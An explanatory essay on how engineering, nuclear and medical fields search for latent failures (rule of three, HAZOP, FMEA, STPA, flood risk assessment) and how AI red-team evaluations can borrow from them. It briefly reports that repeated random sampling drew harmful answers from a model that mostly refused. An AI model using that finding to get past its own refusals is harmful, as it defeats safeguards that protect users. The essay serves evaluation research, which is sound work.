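# How other fields search for hidden failures before disaster, and what AI evaluation can borrow

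## Why normal operation hides failures, and how to judge a search for them

Chemical plants, aircraft, banks, medicines and computer programs can have serious faults for years while appearing to work perfectly. People in several fields have developed routines to look for such faults before they cause accidents. Chemical engineers go through the drawings of a plant pipe by pipe and ask what could go wrong in each. Programmers feed software millions of malformed inputs. Bank supervisors calculate what each bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, and drug regulators search reports of side effects. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) models do similar work in a newer field, and have begun to borrow from the older ones.

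Much of the vocabulary for hidden faults comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) looked back at disasters of the 1980s, such as the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and separated active failures from latent ones. An active failure, such as a pilot's or control-room operator's mistake, does its damage at once. A latent failure causes no visible harm until particular conditions set it off. Reason had human decisions in mind, mostly those of designers and managers. Reason (2000) later wrote of "latent conditions" and noted that the decisions behind them need not be mistakes. In its wider sense, the term "latent failure" covers any fault already present in a system that stays hidden in this way.

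A flat spare tyre is a latent failure. The car drives normally, and the owner finds out only when another tyre bursts.

Reason compared such faults to germs that live in a healthy body and cause disease only in combination with something else, such as stress. The "something else" can be very particular. The night before Challenger's launch was unusually cold. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, was low in the bow because of a very high tide and an unsuitable dock. Nobody can list all such triggers in advance, Reason argued, but someone with enough access and knowledge can look for the faults themselves. There was some evidence that this was the right place to look. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had traced 180 significant events to 387 root causes, and by Reason's reckoning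 operators had initiated only about 8% of them. (How far back an investigator looks for a "root" cause is partly a matter of choice, so the exact share should not carry much weight.)

Reason also said that comparing latent failures to germs would be worthless if people could recognise these failures only in hindsight, after a specific accident. Every practice for finding faults early assumes that people can recognise at least some of them before an accident.

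Normal operation reveals little about hidden failures. *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short list of propositions about accidents, points out that small failures start all the time and that safety devices or alert staff stop nearly all of them. The defences that prevent accidents therefore also hide the faults. A plant with a good record may have few faults, many faults but sound defences, or many faults and poor defences but no trigger so far, and these cases look the same from the outside.

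### What a clean record is worth

Statistics puts a number on this. Suppose a system fails with some fixed probability $p$ each time someone uses it, and $n$ independent uses pass without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. Set the chance of that luck at 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

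If $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. At any higher rate, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. Surgeons needed this rule in the 1990s, when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues gave it to them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), crediting the statistician Hanley and recommending it for series of more than 30 patients.

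If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests don't rule out 0.3%. A system that fails on average once in every 1,000 uses will still pass 1,000 tests without a failure about 37% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

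Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result in terms of waiting time. Start with no opinion about how reliable a program is, and watch it run for a time $t_0$ without failing. The probability that it survives a further time $t$ is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t = t_0$, the answer is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. This assumes the tester starts with no opinion, which may be unrealistic, since engineers do have reasons to trust a careful design. But if the tester starts with an opinion, the conclusion depends almost entirely on it. In one of their examples, a tester who can test for only a thousand hours wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, and can reach that conclusion only by more or less believing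 it before the test begins.

### Where testing runs out

The most dangerous systems must have failure rates far lower than testing can demonstrate. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that shows why the limit is so strict. At exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

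In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to directly test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running ten copies in parallel would cut the wait to 114,000 years, and running ten thousand would cut it to 114 years. A decent estimate of the failure rate would also require far more than one failure.

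They then ruled out the obvious workarounds. The first is to run tests faster than real time. This works for very slow systems. If the software receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing is enough. But flight-control software takes ten or more inputs a second, so tests of that length would be no faster than real time. The second is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend line implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the software was good enough, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The third is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, independently of one another, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But people find the same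 problems hard, so the failures aren't independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

Cheap computing has since made it possible to simulate very long periods of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but the doubt then shifts to whether the simulator and the program that decides what counts as a failure are correct. They also complained that readers had wrongly credited them with setting a fixed numerical limit. How low a failure rate a test can establish depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

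All of this arithmetic, including the rule of three, depends on conditions that real tests often fail to meet. The trials must be independent, the failure rate must stay constant, and the tester must recognise a failure when it happens. Most importantly, the tests must resemble real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which harm happens only on a kind of input that is rare in the test and common in use. A clean test then puts no upper limit on harm in use.

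Dependence between trials also weakens the evidence, but less obviously. When testers write 25 variations on each of a few questions, the answers within a group tend to be similar. Kaur calculates that even a modest correlation of 0.1 within groups cuts the effective sample size to about 29% of the number of trials. A thousand trials without a failure then provide about as much evidence as 290 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 1%.

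### Why an AI model can pass its tests and still fail

An AI evaluation is a planned test of a model. The evaluator chooses questions or tasks, collects the model's outputs, and scores them against a stated standard, often using a second model as the marker. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, some measure how it tends to behave, and in others people attack the model to see whether its safeguards hold. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by a network of government evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that test conditions match real use as far as is practical. Often they do not match, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that changing only the format of a test can shift measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes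 an "evaluation gap" between test results and behaviour in the world, which exists partly because no tester can anticipate everything people will do with a model.

Even a test that closely matches real use is tiny compared with the use that follows. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in service handle billions a day. By the rule of three, a model that gives 1,000 answers without a failure could still fail three million times in a billion. Small tests also make it hard to tell whether a safety measure has worked. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a case in which 2,000 runs typically turned up no failures either before or after extra training on secure examples, so the results didn't show whether the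 training had helped.

Unlike most machines, a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request a thousand times and give a harmful answer the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several small models on 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each once, choosing the most likely word at each step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the randomness switched on, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. An automated judge scored the answers, and over 10,000 attempts even a very low rate of wrong verdicts would inflate the 74% figure, but the gap is still much too wide to ignore. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures also cluster on particular kinds of input, so a long test can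 find no failures simply because it didn't include those inputs.

### Five questions for any search

If waiting for failures is hopeless, someone has to go looking for faults, and then it matters how good the looking is. Five questions apply to every practice, whether the searchers are chemical engineers or AI evaluators:

1. What did it find that nobody knew about?
2. What did it miss?
3. How many of its alarms were false?
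4. Would the fault have come to light anyway?
5. Did anyone act on the finding?

A practice's yield is the number of new, real faults it finds for a given effort. Practitioners like to quote yield because it is easy to count, but it can overstate a practice's value because faults differ enormously in how much they matter. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Finding one of those faults is close to worthless for a single installation, but it prevents about one error a year for a product with 5,000 installations.

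Misses are harder to count, because the searchers don't know what they overlooked. Accidents later reveal some of these faults. To estimate the rest, testers can plant known faults and see how many the search finds. If it finds 16 of 20 planted bugs and 40 real ones, there were roughly 50 real bugs, and ten remain. This estimate holds only if the real bugs are as easy to find as the planted ones, and people tend to plant the sort of bug they already know how to look for. In AI testing, the equivalent of a planted bug is a model known to have the dangerous ability being tested for. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them.

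Testers can also check for false alarms by using negative controls, which are cases known to have no effect, and counting how often the method raises an alarm on them. Researchers who search health records for drug harms calibrate their methods with batches of negative controls. A search needs both checks. In an example of Kaur's, an attack procedure breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the procedure instead broke 85% of acceptable models, the same result would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5, even though the procedure would be just as good at breaking unsafe models.

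The hardest thing to establish is whether a fault would have surfaced anyway, because a prevented disaster leaves no record. If the owner of the car notices the flat spare and pumps it up, nothing happens, but nothing would have happened on most journeys anyway, and nobody can observe what would have followed if the tyre had stayed flat. One can get only partial evidence by asking how long the fault had gone unnoticed, whether somebody else found it independently soon afterwards, or how similar organisations that did not search fared. Reason thought that, because of this, managers see the results of spending on production quickly and clearly, while the feedback on safety spending is mostly negative, comes now and then, and often misleads until there is a major accident. A search that works well can therefore look like a waste of money to the people who pay for it.

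Finally, finding a problem helps prevent disaster only if someone acts on it, and people often don't, as with the tsunami warnings before the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Reason described how managers shield themselves from bad news by blaming careless operators and then listing the safety devices they have already installed. Even when someone makes a repair, it can introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure.

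## Listing how a system could fail: HAZOP, FMEA and STPA

Before anyone builds a system, a team can look for faults by going through the design and listing the ways it could fail. Chemical engineers mostly do this with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Car makers, aerospace firms and hospitals use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Google now uses it on its services.

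A small system can show how they differ. Liquid flows into a tank through a valve and drains to the rest of a plant. A sensor measures the level. A controller opens the valve when the level falls to 40% and closes it when the level reaches 80%. With the valve open, the level rises by ten percentage points a minute. The main thing to avoid is an overflow.

### HAZOP

A HAZOP needs an up-to-date drawing of the plant, a few people who know the plant, and a leader to keep the discussion on track. The group normally includes a designer, an operator and someone from maintenance. They divide the drawing into short sections and write down what each section should do. Then they combine a standard list of guide words (no, more, less, reverse, as well as, part of, other than, and often early and late) with the quantities that matter in that section, such as flow, pressure or level. Each combination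 that makes sense is a deviation. The team records its possible causes, its consequences, the existing safeguards and any action needed.

For the tank's inlet pipe, "no flow" could mean that the valve has stuck shut and the tank will run dry. "Reverse flow" could mean that liquid is running back and contaminating the supply, which could happen if the pipe enters near the bottom of the tank and the supply pressure drops while the valve is open. The guide words exist because few people would think of that unprompted. "More level" leads the team to the overflow. They would probably list a stuck valve and a sensor that reads too low as causes, notice that nothing else would stop the liquid, and recommend a separate high-level switch that closes a second valve.

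The team has to choose how long to make the sections, since deviations are easy to miss in long ones and short ones mean days of repetitive meetings. The international standard IEC 61882 describes the procedure for many industries besides chemicals. According to Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), the changes in the 2016 edition match what process companies already regarded as best practice.

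### FMEA and its risk numbers

An FMEA starts from the parts, or from the steps if the system is a process such as giving a patient a drug. For each part, the team lists the ways it could fail (its failure modes) and what would happen as a result. It then rates each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and detectability. A high detectability score means that people would probably *not* notice the failure in time. Multiplying the ratings gives a risk priority number, and the team usually deals with the highest numbers first. With invented ratings, part of the tank's FMEA might look like this:

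| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Probability | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Reads too low | Overflow | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
| Valve | Sticks open | Overflow | 8 | 4 | 3 | 96 |
| Controller | Stops sending commands | Overflow or empty tank | 8 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| Valve | Sticks shut | Empty tank | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |

Multiplying the ratings in the table has no sound basis. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains why, largely following an earlier critic called Bowles. The ratings only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so multiplying it by the other ratings doesn't produce a meaningful quantity. The products are also very unevenly spread. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and 24 combinations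 of ratings give 60.

The sensor in the table scores 192. A nuisance with a severity of 3 would also score 192 if it happened often (8) and was hard to spot (8). If the team raises both severities by one point, the sensor's score rises to 216, but the nuisance's rises to 256.

The order of the failures can depend on what a point on each scale stands for. Suppose one failure has ratings of 9, 2 and 5, and another has 4, 5 and 5. Multiplying the ratings gives 90 for the first and 100 for the second, so the second ranks higher. But if each extra point on any of the scales meant a doubling of the real quantity, the first failure would be four times as serious as the second. Rating scales rarely specify how much a point represents, so the team can't tell which order is right.

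### STPA

An FMEA team looks for parts that break, and a HAZOP team looks for departures from what the designers intended. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that many accidents in modern systems happen without any component failing. In one of their examples, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When drivers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

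STPA treats safety as a matter of control: something gives commands, something else obeys them, and information comes back. It has four steps, which Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out in order:

1. Define the losses that matter and the hazards that could lead to them. For the tank, the loss might be an injury from spilled liquid, and the hazard is a level too close to the top.
2. Draw the control structure. The controller sends "open" and "close" commands to the valve, and the sensor sends the level back to the controller.
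3. Identify unsafe control actions. For each command, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or apply it for too long.
4. Find causal scenarios, meaning the circumstances in which each unsafe action could happen.

One unsafe action for the tank is that the controller doesn't send "close" when the level is above 80%. In step four, the analysts ask why a working controller would do that. Late or wrong information is a standard possibility, so they look up how the sensor behaves. Suppose it checks itself once a day for three minutes and repeats its last reading during the check to avoid setting off alarms. If a check begins when the tank is 75% full and filling, the controller keeps receiving "75%". The tank overflows two and a half minutes later, thirty seconds before the sensor reports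 the true level, even though the sensor, controller and valve have all done what their specifications require.

The FMEA has no row for this because no component failed. A HAZOP team might find it by considering "more level", but only if someone on the team knew about the self-check and thought of it. The separate high-level switch that the HAZOP team recommended would have prevented this overflow too, which shows that a good safeguard can cover causes that nobody thought of.

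STPA's questions also look rather like HAZOP's guide words. Dennis Bley, an engineer on an advisory committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), made this point when Thomas presented the method to the committee. According to the transcript, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), Thomas agreed that the two lists are close but said that HAZOP's words came from people's experience, whereas STPA's categories come from control theory and leave no logical gaps. That may be true of the categories, but it's much harder to guarantee that analysts will think of every scenario within them.

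### How complete the lists are

In 2009, two teams in the same English hospital trust carried out separate FMEAs of how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams divided the process into similar main steps. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. They also rated the failures so differently that they would have advised the hospitals to fix different things first.

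The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed, by the same reasoning testers use with planted bugs. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or about a third. If its own 50 failures were also about a third of all failures, the total would be nearly 150, and the two lists together contain only 83. The true total would be higher if some failures were obvious to everyone, and lower if the teams sometimes described the same failure in different words.

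Shebl and colleagues then compared the lists with the trust's own incident reports. Over three years, staff had reported 22 relevant incidents, of which 13 were of a kind that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were doses that patients should have received and didn't. A missed dose is about the simplest thing that can go wrong with a medicine, and neither team had thought of it. The teams also expected most of their failures to happen at least once a month, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. (Hospital staff don't report everything, so the reports can't settle who was right about frequency.)

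Who attends affects which failures an FMEA finds. The researchers invited 70 doctors, nurses, pharmacists, laboratory staff and managers, and 14 took part. This is understandable, since a typical hospital FMEA takes about eight people eight meetings, or nearly 100 hours of staff time. But a consultant who saw the results afterwards quickly pointed out other failures the group had missed, such as a failure to check for allergies.

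### STPA against the older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison so far, analysts using STPA found everything the older methods found and many more scenarios, at much lower cost. They are the method's leading advocates, and for details they refer readers to talks at MIT's own STPA workshops. Such uniformly favorable results deserve some suspicion, especially where experts in STPA did the analysis.

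*A Systems Theoretic Application to Design for the Safety of Medical Diagnostic Devices*, an MIT thesis (Balgos, 2012), shows how such a comparison can go wrong. It examines an accident with a machine that analyses patients' blood. Foreign material had blocked a sensor without damaging it. The machine then released a result before its calibration check had finished, because its makers had wanted fast results. The manufacturer's team had earlier carried out an FMECA, an FMEA that also ranks how critical each failure is, and listed fewer than 70 system-level hazards, four of them related to the accident. Balgos, working alone, examined six of the machine's nearly 20 control loops and listed more than 175 hazards, nine of them directly related to the accident.

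But Balgos knew what had happened, which the manufacturer's team could not have known. Balgos also used CAST, a method related to STPA for investigating past accidents. The thesis's claim that CAST's fixed structure removes hindsight bias is hard to accept, because someone who knows the accident has a good idea of how to fill in that structure. The totals don't mean much either, since one analyst can count as a single hazard what another counts as five. The thesis does make a good case that the FMECA team had looked for damage to the sensor and hadn't asked whether an undamaged sensor could give a wrong reading.

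The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, ran a better test. At a nuclear plant, an emergency cooling pump driven by a steam turbine had switched itself off several times during a routine check. An EPRI engineer, Bruce Geddes, gave Thomas and a colleague a diagram of the system without telling them what had gone wrong. About three days later, they came back with a list of possible problems that included the cause.

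The problem began with a closed steam valve that was leaking, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions a minute when the check began. The operators didn't know, because their display showed only the flow of water. To protect the turbine, the control software cut off its steam if it reached 1,000 revolutions a minute before a start signal arrived, and that signal came only when the steam valve was 17% open. The turbine couldn't reach that speed in time from a standstill, but it could when it was already turning, so the software shut down the pump just when it would have been needed in a real emergency.

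Geddes told the NRC committee that everything had worked exactly as designed, and that neither an FMEA nor a fault tree (a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes) would have revealed the problem. Bley objected that the steam valve had leaked. Thomas replied that the designers knew valves leak, but that the software's response had surprised everyone. Whether "every component worked" therefore depends partly on how much a valve can leak and still count as working.

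This was still one event, and Thomas, who did the analysis, is a co-author of the STPA handbook. Geddes stopped the analysts when they reached the right answer, so the test didn't measure how many other items on their list were false alarms. The analysts had found the weak spot, but they may not have identified the whole sequence of events. *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018) lists the late start signal as a possible cause of a somewhat different error, in which the controller opens the turbine's steam supply further when the turbine is already too fast.

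EPRI's engineers chose the case and kept the answer to themselves, which counts against the charge of bias. Geddes had also gone to his first STPA workshop as a sceptic. EPRI's engineers suggested combining STPA with the older methods by starting from the serious losses, working down with a fault tree or a broad FMEA, and using STPA on the digital controls. One of them guessed that this kind of focus could cut a 1,000-page FMEA to about 100 pages.

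### Google's use of STPA

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a program that reduces a service's reserved computing capacity if the service doesn't use it all. In 2021 the program received usage figures that were far too low for a critical service. Working as designed, it calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. It delayed the change for several weeks so that someone could step in, but it warned no one that the change was pending. When the change took effect, it caused a significant outage. Google's engineers had put a lot of effort into the program's calculations but understood much less about where its usage figures came from. They have since found the same imbalance in other systems.

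That outage had already happened, so it illustrates STPA but doesn't test it. More importantly, the article claims that Google's engineers have since used STPA on some of the company's most complex systems and found hundreds of scenarios early enough to act on them before an outage. Each analysis took some engineer-weeks, so the yield is high if most of the scenarios are real. But the article doesn't say how many were false alarms, how serious the typical one was, or how many Google's usual reviews would have caught. Google evidently finds the method worth keeping, since its staff were teaching it alongside Thomas in March 2026 (slides by Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, 2026).

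### Stale diagrams and unused lists

All of these methods depend on a description of the system, and descriptions go out of date. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that detailed diagrams of Google's software are almost always incomplete or old. STPA's simpler control diagrams are easier to keep current, but someone still has to update them. Even a correct diagram can mislead. The nuclear plant's diagram correctly showed a steam valve as closed, but the valve leaked. When Thomas raised this sort of possibility, Geddes at first answered that the plant had maintenance and regular tests to prevent it. The analysis needs people who know the system well, but they are also the most likely to dismiss a scenario as impossible.

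Someone then has to act on the list. *Documentation framework for healthcare simulation quality improvement activities* describes a hospital team that looked for hazards by acting out patient care. The team had to report what it found but had no authority to fix it. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods in Pediatric and Adolescent Hospital Care*, a 2025 review of 18 studies, found that ten evaluated the effect of the proposed improvements. Some teams recalculated their risk priority numbers after making changes and reported that the numbers had fallen. One team calculated its new numbers by assuming that staff had made the changes, so the numbers would have fallen even if staff had changed nothing.

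## Estimating the risk of earthquakes, floods and fires at nuclear plants

An FMEA's risk numbers only rank failures. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), also called probabilistic risk assessment, to try to estimate how often an accident will happen, even one that no plant has ever had. Serious accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency by counting them, so they break each accident into smaller events, estimate how likely those are, and combine the results. Some researchers now want to apply PSA to AI.

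### From a flood to a damaged core

To estimate the flood risk at a reactor beside a river, analysts start with a hazard curve, which gives the chance each year that a flood will exceed a given height. For example, the chance might be 14 in 10,000 for 6 metres, 4 in 10,000 for 8 metres and 1 in 10,000 for 10 metres. Subtracting these gives a chance of 10 in 10,000 (1 in 1,000) for a flood of 6–8 metres and 3 in 10,000 for a flood of 8–10 metres.

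Next they estimate fragility, the chance that a piece of equipment fails in a flood of a given height. A wall in good condition may keep out all the water until the flood reaches the top, but a worn door seal can leak at a much lower water level.

An event tree then sets out what could happen after the flood arrives, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works. Suppose a flood of 6–8 metres always cuts off power from the grid. Two emergency generators should then start. If they fail, staff can still cool the reactor with a portable pump. If the pump fails too, the fuel overheats and the core is damaged.

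The analysts use a fault tree to trace what could make the generators fail and estimate how likely that is. The generators fail if water enters their room through the door (a chance of 0.25) or through an unsealed cable conduit (0.2). They could also break down independently, but if each does so one time in 50, both will do so only one time in 2,500, which is rare enough to ignore. The chance that water gets in by at least one route is 1 − (0.75 × 0.8) = 0.4. If the portable pump fails half the time, the chance of core damage is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A second generator hardly helps, because the same water would disable both.

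The analysts do the same for bigger floods. They multiply each chance of core damage by the frequency of the flood, and the sum is the core damage frequency:

| Flood height | Frequency per year | Chance of core damage | Core damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–8 m | 10 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 2.0 in 10,000 |
| 8–10 m | 3 in 10,000 | 0.7 | 2.1 in 10,000 |
| Above 10 m | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 in 10,000 |
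| Total | | | 5.1 in 10,000 |

Floods below 10 metres account for about 80% of the risk, even though only the highest floods are certain to damage the core. If the plant had been designed for a 10-metre flood and the analysts looked only at higher ones, they would report a risk of 1 in 10,000 and miss the other 80%. The calculation also helps to choose repairs. Sealing the conduit is inexpensive and would lower the chance of core damage in the smallest floods from 0.2 to 0.125, which would cut the total risk by about 15%.

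Analysts can't include an unsealed conduit in a fault tree if they don't know about it, so they also do a plant walkdown, in which a team goes through the buildings and checks them against the drawings.

The first full assessment of this kind was the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. WASH-1400 concluded that small leaks and human errors mattered more than the huge pipe break that regulators had worried about most. Reviewers later criticised the study for greatly understating its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, the kind of accident WASH-1400 had emphasised happened at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about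 half the core melted.

Even so, the study's analysts looked at fire mainly because there had just been one, at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. *Qualitative PRA Insights from Operational Events* (Siu, Gifford and colleagues, 2018) reports that this fire led to the study's rough estimate of fire risk, and that a full method followed later.

### What American plant owners found

In 1991 the NRC asked the owners of every American nuclear plant to look for vulnerabilities to earthquakes, fires, high winds, floods and nearby accidents. It received 70 submissions and described the results in *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program* (2002).

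Hardly any owners declared a "vulnerability", but 70% of plants proposed improvements against earthquakes, and owners listed about 240 improvements against fire. Owners used the word "vulnerability" in different ways. The few who reported a seismic vulnerability described much the same problems that others called "outliers" or "anomalies", so the number of declared vulnerabilities greatly understates what the programme found. Only two owners declared a vulnerability to fire, and one of them, the owner of the Quad Cities plant, withdrew the claim after a second, more detailed analysis. That analysis counted some improvements that the first analysis had prompted, so the original finding was not clearly a false alarm.

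Many of the repairs were simple. Owners strengthened the anchors that hold equipment to the floor, tied up gas bottles and ladders, and replaced missing bolts. About 60% of the fire improvements concerned procedures and training. Walkdowns uncovered many of the problems, and at sites with little earthquake risk the NRC considered them the most important part of the search for seismic weak points.

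The calculations were less convincing. Estimates of core damage from fire ranged from about 4 in 100 million to 2 in 10,000 per year, a 5,000-fold spread. Some of that spread reflects real differences between plants, but the owners also used such different methods that the NRC warned against comparing their results. Many owners had little confidence in their own fire estimates. The estimates still showed that fire was too important to ignore, since in about a quarter of the submissions it contributed more to the estimated risk of core damage than all the plant's internal faults.

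NRC reviewers judged whether the methods and results looked reasonable, but did not verify any of the results. They made follow-up visits to only four plants. Some of the proposed improvements came without a firm promise to carry them out.

No owner declared a vulnerability to flooding either, though NRC's *High Winds, Floods, and Other External Events*, a chapter of the same study, lists 32 flood-related improvements that owners had made or were considering. Of the 70 submissions, 12 estimated the flood risk numerically. The other 58 ruled out floods by comparing the plant with the NRC's 1975 review criteria and doing a walkdown.

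This screening saves a lot of work, but it can go wrong. In a few cases, raising the critical flood level by perhaps a few inches would have changed the estimated frequency enough that the owner could no longer rule floods out. For high winds, one owner had left out speeds of 108 to 125 miles an hour, and including them raised the estimated risk fourfold. One owner relied on sandbags to a height of nine feet, and others on barriers made of logs or concrete beams, without reporting any tests of whether these would work. But many owners also made pessimistic assumptions, such as the highest waves arriving together with the highest water.

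### Holes in the wall

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, American inspectors and owners checked the plants again. Some emergency pumps wouldn't run when staff tested them in the first round, according to the NRC's *Summary of Observations TI 2515 183*. In 2012 the NRC ordered every owner to do a more thorough flood walkdown.

After a search at the St. Lucie plant in Florida, the owner reported and fixed one problem, which was missing and damaged seals in conduits leading from manholes. In January 2014, heavy rain and a blocked drain sent about 50,000 gallons of water into the building that houses the reactor's emergency cooling pumps. The water came through two other conduits, which had no flood barriers. Workers eventually found six such conduits, which the plant had installed in 1978 and 1982. NRC inspectors had walked through in 2011 and again after the owner's search without noticing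 them. *Flooding at a Florida Nuclear Plant* (Lochbaum, 2018), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group that often criticises the NRC, describes the flood in detail.

This was a clear miss, and a lack of imagination does not explain it, because the owner had just found faults of exactly this kind elsewhere in the plant. The event was mild. The reactor kept running, all the equipment needed for a safe shutdown still worked, and staff improvised a way to drain the water. But Siu and colleagues (2018) point out that the water had not even reached the height the plant was supposed to withstand.

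At Arkansas Nuclear One, inspections that began in 2013 found more than 100 previously unknown defects in the flood barriers, including barriers that were specified in the design but never installed, NS Energy reported. Bensi, Ferrante and Philip (2015), in *Assessment of Flood Fragility for Nuclear Power Plants*, note that unsealed conduits were common in recent flooding events. They also say that engineers have no standard test for flood barriers, although they have extensive tests for fire seals. Fragility estimates in flood assessments therefore depend heavily on judgement.

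Some owners preferred to rely on their clean records. In 2010, NRC inspectors criticised the flood protection at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska. According to UCS's *Disaster by Design/ Safety by Intent #48*, the owner replied that the plant had run for over three decades without a flood that required it. By the rule of three, 30 years without such a flood can't rule out a 10% chance of one each year. The NRC rejected the argument, and the following summer the Missouri River surrounded the plant's main buildings and stayed high for months.

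### Fukushima

When Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) planned the Fukushima Daiichi plant in the 1960s, it prepared for a water level of 3.1 metres, based on the tsunami that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a better method. Engineers modelled the earthquakes behind known tsunamis, then varied details such as each earthquake's position and angle to allow for uncertainty. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, a chronology of what the company knew and did, puts the water level under this method at 5.4 to 5.7 metres. TEPCO raised some pumps and made buildings more watertight.

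The weakness of this method is that moving or tilting a past earthquake doesn't make it much bigger. By using it, the engineers had in effect assumed that the largest earthquake on record was about the largest possible. To measure how much this kind of assumption matters, Sugino, Iwabuchi and Imamura (2017), in *Scenario Tsunami Source Modeling and Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment Method*, calculated the chance of a tsunami as high as the one in 2011 at a point off the Fukushima coast, as of the day before it happened. With the earthquake sizes that Japanese experts expected at the time, the chance was less than 1 in a million per year. When they let neighbouring sections of the fault break together and produce bigger earthquakes than any on record, it was about 1 in 1,000.

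Sugino and colleagues built the second model after the disaster, so it benefits from hindsight, but some of the evidence was available beforehand. Large earthquakes are rarer than small ones in a fairly regular proportion. The team used this rule to extrapolate from moderate earthquakes recorded between 1980 and February 2011, and the result was close to the official estimate of how often an earthquake like that of 2011 occurs.

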